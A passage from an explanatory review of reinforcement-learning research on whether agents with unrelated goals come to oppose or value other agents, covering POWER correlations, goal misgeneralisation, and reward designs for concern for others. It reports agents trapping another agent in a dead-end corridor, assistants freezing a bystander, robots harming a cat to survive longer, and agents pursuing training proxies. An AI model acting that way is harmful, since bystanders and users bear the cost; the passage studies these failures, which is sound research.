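If H's POWER in some state is 0.9 when A has the same goal and 0.6 when A's goal is unrelated, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 at β = 0.2. As β rises from 0 to 1, each state's pair of POWER values moves in a straight line from its values for unrelated goals to its values for the same goal, and the correlation across states passes through zero. Harris and Suo note that the shape of this curve depends strongly on the mixing procedure. If each AI's goal were a blend of the human's goal and something else, the correlation could cross zero at a different β.

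They also warn that correlation is a bad measure of agreement for practical purposes, because an optimiser seeks out extreme values. For example, a human and an AI might assign the same rewards to 80 of the 81 joint states, while the remaining state has the AI's highest reward, 1, and the human's lowest, 0. Their rewards would still have a correlation of about 0.93 across the states, but a far-sighted AI would go straight to the one state they disagree about.

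In this setting, unrelated goals fall on the competitive side of the 0.2 threshold, and some positive agreement is needed to cross it. The threshold does not establish a safe amount of agreement for any real system.

### A maze and a blocked corridor

The last set of experiments moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Their goals were independent throughout. Harris and Suo varied the planning horizon with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.99. They also barred the agents from overlapping, so an agent standing in a corridor blocked the way. This rule removes the 31 states in which both agents occupy the same cell, leaving 930.

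The correlations between the agents' POWERs were as follows:

| | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long horizon (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so the result was not peculiar to the nine-cell board. But a correlation measures how consistently one agent's good positions are bad for the other, not how much either stands to lose. In one short-horizon comparison with overlap allowed, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where it had more choices. An agent with no choices would have a POWER of about 0.5. A's extra choices therefore reduced H's benefit from its own choices by about 15%, which is a real loss but still left H much better off than if it had been unable to choose.

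The rule against overlapping reversed this comparison. The corridor cell was next to H, so A now stood in H's way there, and H's POWER fell to 0.640, compared with 0.651 when A was at the junction. A's POWER was also lower when the agents stood side by side. Both agents therefore did better with some distance between them, and this common interest moved the correlation from −0.54 to −0.45. Letting the agents obstruct each other made their interests less opposed, at least for agents that hardly look beyond the next step.

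For far-sighted agents, the same rule made things worse because the maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right. If H was inside the corridor, A could trap it by standing at the entrance. H's POWER was much lower in the two cells where it could be trapped this way. A's POWER was highest when H was in one of those cells and A was two steps away from being able to block the exit.

This is the only case in these experiments where A clearly gains from restricting H. Harris and Suo do not spell out why trapping H helps A, but a likely reason is that A's reward depends on both agents' positions, so A controls more of the joint state when it can hold H in place. If so, the incentive again depends on A having preferences about where H stands. A courier that counted only parcels would gain nothing by trapping the sorter, unless the sorter got in its way when free.

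Replying to a comment on the first post, Harris added a qualification. To block the corridor, A has to stay at its entrance and give up its own freedom of movement. On average over its possible goals, A did better by keeping its own options open than by trapping H. Being *able* to trap H was what had value, in case A's goal turned out to call for it.

The option had no visible value to A at low discount factors. Harris and Suo were surprised to see its value appear fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which corresponds to a planning horizon of about ten steps. This suggests that an agent that seems harmless at one planning horizon may have a reason to restrict others at a slightly longer one, even if its goals stay the same. However, they noticed this while trying different discount factors and did not publish the data.

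Longer planning did not always make the agents more competitive. Harris had suggested in the first post that it might, because far-sighted agents place the most value on a few central positions and could fight over them. But when the agents could pass through each other, the longer horizon weakened the negative correlation from −0.54 to −0.32. When they could not, the correlation was −0.45 at both horizons. The corridor produced a conflict that only far-sighted agents could exploit, and a maze without dead ends might not produce one.

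### How far the results reach

The first post describes the experiments as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources. In the third post, however, Harris and Suo write that their conclusions are grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation". They ran hundreds of experiments and described a handful. They believe the negative correlation is robust, but add that they could be wrong and that it would be good news if they were.

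The experiments prove that agents with unrelated goals can have opposed interests in positions and options, and they show in detail how this happens, but not how often it happens elsewhere. Harris and Suo point out that real-world rewards are sparser than theirs and often very uneven, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. Two agents that each care about only a few outcomes might rarely interfere with each other, or they might fight hard over one thing that both need.

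Gladstone AI released the code as a package called POWERplay in October 2022, so the results should be easy to check, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The closest later work is *When Empowerment Disempowers*, in which Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained an AI in gridworlds with more than one human to increase one person's empowerment, meaning their ability to control the environment. This could significantly reduce another person's control. Unlike Agent A, their AI had an explicitly helpful goal, but the person it wasn't helping was in much the same position as H.

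The experiments also leave out much of this question. They bear on H's welfare and options, since H can lose reward and freedom of movement. But they provide no evidence on whether A would keep H running, because nothing in the grid can damage H or switch it off. H also has no skill that A lacks. It cannot open a gate or carry anything, so it has little chance to become useful. Harris and Suo mention two friends playing Minecraft, a video game about mining and building. Only one of them can mine a particular block of gold, but they may both benefit from building things together. Harris and Suo expect that the correlation between such players' POWERs could be positive overall. A maze with a door that only H can open would test this directly, and the released code should make it fairly easy to build.

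## What deep reinforcement learning agents pursue outside their training

The gridworld agents pursued exactly what their reward functions measured, but a trained neural network may pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. If this correlate involves another agent, the network could come to value that agent even though the reward function has no term for that agent.

### The coin at the end of the level

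The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation date from 2021. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and competently went to the end of the level.

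The reward function was correct throughout, but moving right earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for this kind of failure: training must be varied enough to teach general skills, and there must be a *proxy*, another goal that is correlated with reward during training but not afterward. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions. Whether an agent then learns the proxy depends mainly on how easy it is to learn with the agent's network and training algorithm.

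Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a later paper about the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A network need not contain a single objective. The agents of Langosco and colleagues had an *actor*, which picks the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward, and the two learned different proxies. Behaviour is therefore a safer guide to a learned objective than the network's internals. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire for it, but the system must have the capabilities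 it needs for the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise its failure would be one of skill.

### An agent that followed the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe one case that involves a second agent. The learner moves around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting an incorrect one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the learner learned to copy it because that was easier than exploring.

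Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always followed an incorrect order. The learner could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake and start exploring, but it kept following the anti-expert and collecting penalties. Its skill at following left it with a lower score than an agent that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

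This agent came from research on learning by demonstration and was not designed to fail. The original paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the agent follows incorrect demonstrations and repeats the incorrect path after the demonstrator has left. The paper doesn't establish whether the agent remembers a route through space or an order of spheres.

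The reward function counted only spheres, yet the learner's behaviour came to depend on another agent, the demonstrator. Regard for others might arise from an arbitrary reward function in this way. But the demonstrator mattered as a guide. It followed a fixed script, and nothing the learner did shows any concern for how well the demonstrator fared. The learner also kept following the same path after the demonstrator left, which fits the idea that it was using the demonstrator for information. As in the warehouse test with the wedged gate, an experimenter could test for concern by letting the demonstrator get stuck behind an obstacle once the learner no longer needed directions, and seeing whether the learner would remove the obstacle even if doing so reduced its own reward.

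### Keys, shields and trees

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents came closer to treating a means as an end. The agents collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered their discounted reward.

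The sorter that holds a gate open for the courier plays the same role as a key. If the courier needed the gate open in every training run, its network might learn to keep the sorter working, and keep doing so even after someone wedged the gate open and the sorter was no longer needed. This learned concern would probably be for the sorter's continued operation rather than its welfare, since holding the gate open required only a working sorter.

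An agent can also keep defending itself against others after they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Colliding with a monster reduced its reward by 1, but a shield would destroy the monster. Training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

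An agent may also destroy something useful before it learns what the thing is worth. In a third environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent chopped so clumsily that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole forest, then went a long period with almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the trees died out permanently. A courier that takes the sorter apart may likewise find out about the gate too late, because the value of a working sorter can influence its policy only if the courier has experienced the difference during training.

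### What 298 agents preferred in a maze

In these cases, researchers recognised the proxy after the fact. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it would pursue. They placed agents in 8 × 8 mazes that contained an object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, every other step gave a reward of −0.1, and each run lasted at most 200 steps.

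The agents were image-processing networks with 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young trained them for 3 million steps per stage with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. In a second stage, they trained copies of all 12 agents on each of eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents and brought the main analysis to 108. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, an object that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298 agents.

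For the test, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent 100 times with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. An agent that had seen only one object at a time had never been trained to choose between two, so its choices could have been erratic.

They were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent picks object A over object B with probability

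σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This shows that each agent had something close to a stable ranking of objects, including objects it had never encountered. It does not show that the ranking could have been predicted from the agent's training.

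Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red things. But the cross was an unusually strong feature, and an agent trained on a red diamond mainly went for red. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were black too. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an earlier maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. We therefore can't assume that the same kind of feature will dominate in every environment.

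Agents also retained what they learned in the first stage through the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still valued blue things and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same pattern, which raises the question of what would remain after many rounds of retraining.

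When an agent's old and new goals shared a feature, what it already valued interfered with learning to value the new feature. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent could already reach the goal by seeking red, so it had little need to learn about the shape.

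### How value spreads from one goal to another

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten numbers, w. A list φ of zeros and ones describes each object, with a 1 for its colour and a 1 for its shape. A table of numbers S, the *saliency matrix*, determines how fast each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features. The agent's value for an object is

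v(φ) = φ · Sw,

and σ(v) is the probability that the agent reaches the object when nothing else is on offer. A value of 0 therefore means even odds.

Training changes w in whatever direction makes reaching the goal more likely. The model includes a bonus for unpredictability, with a weight τ, because real agents don't reach their goal every time. For a goal φ_g with value v_g, each training step moves w in proportion to

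(1 − τv_g) σ(v_g) (1 − σ(v_g)) Sᵀφ_g,

where Sᵀ is the table S with its rows and columns exchanged. The direction Sᵀφ_g stays the same throughout a stage, and the movement stops when v_g reaches 1/τ. If w starts at zero, training on φ_g therefore gives any other object φ′ the value

v(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖².

The simplest choice for S is the identity matrix, which weights all features equally, with no spillover between different features. The fraction is then the number of features the two objects share, divided by two. For an agent trained on a red cross, a blue cross or a red ring shares one feature and gets half the red cross's value. A blue ring shares neither and gets zero.

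The matrix that fits the agents best is different. In SSᵀ, which measures similarity as the network seems to treat it, the entry for crosses is 8.9 and the entry for red is 4.5, so a shared shape carries over more value than a shared colour. Some entries linking different features are negative. The entry for crosses and rings is −1.5, so training on crosses makes rings less attractive. The fitted agents also start with a slight reluctance to pursue anything, because every number in w begins at −0.37 instead of zero. The table applies the published numbers to an agent trained on a red cross. Of its last three columns, only the final one includes this reluctance.

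| Object | Share of the red cross's value, identity matrix | Share of the red cross's value, fitted matrix | Chance of reaching the object when it is alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 1 | 81% |
| Blue cross | 0.5 | 0.63 | 64% |
| Red ring | 0.5 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Blue ring | 0 | −0.13 | 10% |

The model also reproduces the effects of a second stage of training. With the identity matrix again and 1/τ set to 1, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. The second stage trains on a red cross, which is already worth 0.5 because of its colour, so it adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Diamond keeps its value of 0.5, red rises to 0.75, and cross gets 0.25, half the value it would have had without the first stage.

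The model used one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents and correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.71% of cases, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when Brown and Young excluded runs that reached neither object. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model, but it did almost as well on held-out agents. A version given only the last training stage did much worse. A version given both stages but not their order did nearly as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

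Brown and Young used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. They trained each agent from a single random seed, in at most two stages. The model also treats an object's value as a sum over its features, which suits objects made up of a colour and a shape but may not suit many others. They also mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of salient features and early goals.

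### From coloured shapes to other agents

These mazes contain no other agents, so applying the results to concern for others is extrapolation. If the model did carry over, an agent would value others to the extent that their features resembled what had brought it reward. Some would therefore have positive value to it and others might have negative value, like the blue ring, whereas a reward function with no term for other agents gives them all zero value.

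The courier's reward comes from parcels at the dock. If the sorter is brown and box-shaped, the courier might be drawn to it and might try to carry it to the dock. In Brown and Young's experiment, to "value" an object is to go and reach it, as the mouse in a maze values cheese. Valuing an object in this sense doesn't imply keeping it in good condition.

An agent would come to value others' welfare only if the features rewarded in its training were related to how others fare. Suppose a robot earned reward for bringing ten patients what they had asked for. Its network might learn a feature such as "this person got what they wanted", which would also apply to an eleventh patient. The model would then predict some concern for the new patient, and perhaps less for an animal or another robot. But the network might just as easily have learned to respond to hospital beds. People can't tell from the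 task which of two overlapping features a network will learn, as conflicting results on colour and shape show even for very simple objects. Language models go through several training stages with far richer features, so they need to be studied in separate experiments.

Persistence is more encouraging for a designer who wants concern for others to last. If an early stage did teach an agent to value others, the agent might largely keep that value through a later stage with an unrelated goal, as Brown and Young's agent did with blue diamonds. But the second stage of their experiment never penalised the old value. The mazes without distractors contained nothing blue or diamond-shaped for the agent to waste time on. A later goal that penalised concern for others would be a harder test of whether that concern lasts.

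### Training on the situations where goals differ

Researchers can reduce goal misgeneralisation by training the agent in situations where pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the real goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is easy if someone already knows the proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that would find such situations automatically.

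The method relies on *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would collect in a level and what the agent's policy collects. When an agent follows a proxy, its regret is zero in levels where the proxy and the real goal agree and high where they differ. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. In *minimax-regret* training, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to do better on them.

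This should help because it limits the agent's regret in its worst level, not only on average. Suppose that total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and that the goals differ in 1% of training levels. A policy that ignores the real goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may not correct it. But if the agent's regret is at most 0.01 in its worst level, it can't lose more than 0.01 on average in any mixture of levels, even one where the goals always differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both points in general form. The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and covers only levels that the adversary can choose. The reward function must also be right in the rare levels where the goals differ.

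The experiments tested the idea in three small maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the corner. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The share of training levels in which the goals differed ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

- With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, agents misgeneralised until this share reached about 10% in the corner game and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish game.
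- In the corner game, every regret-based method they tried still worked at a share of 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed.
- The best combination worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. It used ACCEL, a method whose adversary also edits levels to make similar ones, together with an exact calculation of the best possible reward.

That exact calculation is possible only because a program can solve these small mazes. In most real tasks, the adversary would have to estimate the best possible reward, for instance from the highest reward the agent has earned in the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. The agent rarely earned high rewards by chance in the unusual levels, so the adversary underestimated the regret there and neglected the levels the agent most needed to train on.

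Better training of this kind brings the learned objective closer to the reward function. Whether that helps other agents depends on what the function rewards. If it included a term for the sorter's welfare, but the sorter's interests rarely conflicted with a delivery in training, minimax-regret training would present more of those conflicts and teach the courier to respect the term. If the reward function counts only parcels, the same method would train the courier to disregard the sorter's welfare. A courier that has somehow learned to take the 17-step detour has a regret of 0.02 in every level where the 15-step route would wreck the sorter's shelves. An adversary that could detect a loss that small would keep presenting those levels until the courier stopped taking the detour.

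## Agents trained among other agents, with and without a reward for others' welfare

The courier has so far been the only learner in the warehouse. If the sorter learned too, each robot's reward would depend on what the other had learned to do, and treating the other well might then increase a robot's own reward. Researchers have tested this idea in small games and gridworlds. In some experiments, each agent earned reward only for its own results, while in others the designers added a reward for how other agents fared.

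### Games in which selfish learners do badly

Many of these experiments use *social dilemmas*, in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all do so than if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues) uses a version in which two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2. Defecting therefore adds 0.2 to a player's reward whatever the other player does. The agents played for 100 rounds and could see what both had done in the previous round, so they could have learned to cooperate only with cooperators. Ordinary self-interested learners ended up defecting and got 0.

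In a *sequential social dilemma*, agents face the same conflict spread over space and time. They make many moves instead of choosing once between "cooperate" and "defect", and a selfish move may do its damage much later. In the game Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. As waste builds up in a nearby river, the apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. An agent can clean the river, but it has to leave the orchard to do so and gets no reward for the work. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and don't grow back at all where none remain.

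Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, ran Cleanup and Harvest with groups of five agents for 1,000 steps per game. Agents rewarded only for their own results scored a group total of about 0 in Cleanup, where no apples grow unless somebody cleans. In Harvest they scored about 400, which is what a group gets by picking as fast as it can. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, found similar results with slightly different versions of the games. Their selfish groups averaged −10 in Cleanup and 588 in HarvestPatch, a form of Harvest with apples in separate patches. Groups with an added concern for others reached 1,553 in HarvestPatch.

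In the experiments on goal misgeneralisation, the agent that cleared its own forest eventually learned to leave some trees standing. An agent in Harvest has much less chance to learn similar restraint, because another agent can take any apple it leaves. Similarly, in Cleanup, the apples that grow after an agent cleans go to whoever is in the orchard, so training reinforces picking apples but does little to reinforce cleaning.

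### Peace and teamwork without concern

Agents in both games can also fire a beam at each other, which takes 1 point of reward from the shooter and 50 from the target. Early in training, McKee and colleagues' selfish agents fired so often that their rewards were negative, but they soon learned to stop. The shooter's own penalty was reason enough to stop, since firing brought it nothing directly, so the later peace doesn't show that the agents had come to care about not hurting each other. The same agents still failed to look after the apples or the river.

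Selfish agents may also work together when doing so increases their own reward. In another game from Kong and colleagues, an agent can catch a hare alone for a reward of 1, or join at least one other agent to catch a stag worth 10, which the hunters share equally. Two hunters get 5 each, so a selfish agent should go for the stag if it can count on a partner. It needs the partner only to stand next to the stag until they catch it. The partner matters to it as a means to reward, as the sorter does to a courier that needs the gate open.

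Kong and colleagues wanted agents to cooperate in harder games too, so they built a method called LASE, in which agents give away part of their reward. Agent i's total is

r_i,total = Σⱼ w_ji r_j,

where r_j is what agent j earns in the game and w_ji is the share that j passes to i. The sum includes w_ii, the share that i keeps for itself. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma gave away a fixed share w. Each would receive 1 − w of its own reward and w of the other's, and cooperating would be the better choice, whatever the other player did, once w exceeded 1/7. At w = 0.2, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.92, which is less than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

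LASE agents vary the share of their reward that they give away. Each agent estimates how much reward it can expect after another agent's latest action, and compares this with the average over all the actions it thought the other might take. It gives more if the action was unexpectedly helpful and nothing if it was harmful. When Kong and colleagues simulated how such agents learn, the agents ended up more likely than not to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The recipient of a gift has a stake in the giver's success, because a giver that does badly has less to share. But gifts depend on how helpful the recipient is, so an agent that is no use to anyone gets nothing, however badly it is doing.

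### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that works for one person has no reason to help anyone else nearby. In the two-agent gridworlds described earlier, an agent could lose POWER to another whose goal was unrelated to its own. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied the same risk for a bystander when the other agent is trying to help someone else. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander followed a fixed path-planning program towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. Only the assistant learned, and its reward depended only on the user.

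Yang and colleagues measured how well the bystander fared by its *empowerment*, meaning its influence over its own future:

E(s) = I(A ; S_H | s),

where A is the agent's sequence of actions over the next H steps, starting from state s, and S_H is the state at the end of them. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about the outcome. For example, suppose an agent looks one step ahead and picks each of four moves equally often. If every move leads to a different cell, the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes hem it in so that it stays put whatever it does, its empowerment is 0.

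In the experiments, a program estimated an agent's empowerment three steps ahead by trying each of the agent's possible first moves many times, having all agents otherwise move at random, and recording where the agent ended up. The estimate therefore reflects how much freedom the assistant's past actions have left the bystander, but not how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next moves.

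Yang and colleagues say an assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over a whole run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help the user reach an inferred goal |
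|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The 96% is the clearest sign of harm. These assistants repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant does this to stop movements it treats as noise interfering with the user's goal. An assistant that increases the user's empowerment has less reason to freeze the bystander, because it already assumes random bystander movement when it estimates empowerment.

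The other percentages are harder to interpret. Even a tiny drop counts under the definition, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was as likely to be good as bad would score about 50%. The trained assistant is also compared with one that moves boxes at random, which will sometimes free people by accident. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs to reach that corner. This counts as disempowerment, although the bystander would have been just as stuck without any assistant. The layouts were also not a random sample of shared spaces, because the program that generated them always started the user in a spot where boxes could trap it.

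The assistant sometimes harmed the bystander more actively. When it could only push boxes, it sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. This happened when the assistant was increasing the user's empowerment, but not when it was helping the user reach an inferred goal. Whether the bystander was harmed depended on the assistant's objective as well as the layout, even though both objectives were meant to help the user and neither mentioned the bystander.

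### Adding others' rewards to the agent's own

A designer can deal with this directly by writing the other agents into the reward function. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, do so for an agent that shares a place with others who will use it later, such as students with a common kitchen. The agent gets its ordinary reward r₁, multiplied by a weight α₁, at every step. On its last step, it also gets a reward for the state s′ in which it leaves the place:

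r = α₁ r₁ + γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′).

V(s′) is the future reward that another agent can expect from s′. The agent may be unsure who will come next or what they want, so it weights each possible V by its probability P(V). Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". When α₂ is above zero, the other agent's welfare has terminal value. Suppose the courier's short route would reduce the sorter's expected future reward from 0.5 to 0. With α₁ = 1, an α₂ of 0.05 would be enough to make the courier take the 17-step detour.

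In the kitchen experiments, every step reduced the agent's reward by 1. An agent without the added term didn't take the one step needed to close the fridge, so the food spoiled and the next agent couldn't do its task. With both coefficients at 1, the agent closed the fridge. It also took two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen for someone with an allergy, and one extra step to turn on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next agent two steps.

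Larger coefficients did not always improve the overall result. In a second environment, the first agent had to use a key that the next agent would also need. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key, and when α₂ was small and positive, it returned the key with little or no loss of its own reward. At high values it carried materials to the factory for the other agent, and the average reward of the two fell. In another test, one agent's reward fell by 20 whenever somebody walked through its garden. An acting agent that counted this loss tenfold built a fence, which reduced its own reward by 50 and forced a third agent to take a longer route.

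The method needs a reasonable estimate of what other agents can expect from each state, and a wrong estimate may lead the agent to harm them. It also adds up rewards that different agents may measure on very different scales. If the others' expected future reward is negative, the agent may have an incentive never to finish, because it receives that negative amount only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, each of its own steps gives it a negative reward, and it can finish.

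McKee and colleagues used a different formula for agents that act at the same time. It comes from research on *social value orientation*, a psychological measure of how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. An agent's reward angle is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / its own reward),

and it is trained to maximise

U = r − w |θ_target − θ|,

where r is its own reward and w sets how much the division matters. An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, one with a target of 45° wants an equal division, and one with a target of 90° wants the others to have everything. The table shows the average group totals. Equality is 1 if all agents get the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

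| Target angles in the population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents with a 45° target, which favors an equal division of rewards, did hardly better in Cleanup than selfish ones. One reason may be that the angle in the formula depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so an equal division of very little meets the target as well as an equal division of plenty. Nor does such an agent simply value the others' welfare, because once they are ahead of it, any further gain for them moves the angle away from the target and lowers U.

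In the all-altruist groups, every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but some agents still had to collect them. Most agents did the unrewarded work and a few took nearly all the reward, which is why equality was so low. Mixed groups avoided this problem and did best in Cleanup. In two mixed groups that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often spared the last apple in a patch. McKee and colleagues had chosen w by testing it on all-altruist groups, which probably favours those groups. The method also requires each agent to know what all the others earn, which agents outside a game rarely know.

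### When the other agent's rewards are unknown

An agent could instead imagine itself in the other's place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, build this into a standard method that learns Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Their agent constructs an imaginary state s_swap in which it and the other agent have changed places, and asks how well it would do there. It then learns to choose actions by the combined value

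y_emp = β y + (1 − β) γ maxₐ Q(s_swap, a),

where y is the ordinary estimate of its own future reward and β is its selfishness. At β = 1 the formula ignores the other agent.

Bussmann and colleagues trained robots with a reward of 1 for every step they stayed in operation. Each robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random, and when the two collided, their positions determined which one was harmed. The most selfish robots harmed the cat most often and survived longest. A harmed cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot, so the reward for staying in operation gave the robot an incentive to harm the cat. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

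In a second test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. Each got a reward of 1 for its first battery, 0.9 for its second, and so on, regardless of how many the other had taken. The division was most equal at β = 0.5. At β = 1 the robot took many of the batteries, and at β = 0.25 it took fewer than the human.

Bussmann and colleagues' method, Empathic DQN, doesn't require the other agent's reward function, but it assumes that function resembles the learning agent's own. That assumption is reasonable for physical damage but much less so for tastes and tasks. For example, a robot may get reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which a cat would not share. A similar assumption caused a failure in the kitchen experiments, where one agent judged the next cook's prospects by what it could do itself. Because it had no allergy, it cleaned the kitchen without disinfecting it, and the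 next cook, who did have one, still couldn't use it. The cat experiment also relied on hand-written code to swap the robot's and cat's positions, and it gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight.

A helper might not need to know what another agent wants if it can give that agent more options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, base their method on the theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Their helper maximises

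Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ),

where C(sₜ) measures the choice available to another agent, called the leader, at step t. They tried three measures:

- *Discrete choice* counts the states that the leader could reach within n steps.
- *Entropic choice* also takes account of how evenly the leader's movements spread over those states.
- *Immediate choice* looks only at how unpredictable the leader's next action is.

In a simple maze, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open for the leader, provided it looked far enough ahead. In a game where two agents must stand beside an apple to collect it, the leader earned about as much with this helper as with one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the three helpers got a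 signal at every step, while the others got one only when a pursuer caught the leader.

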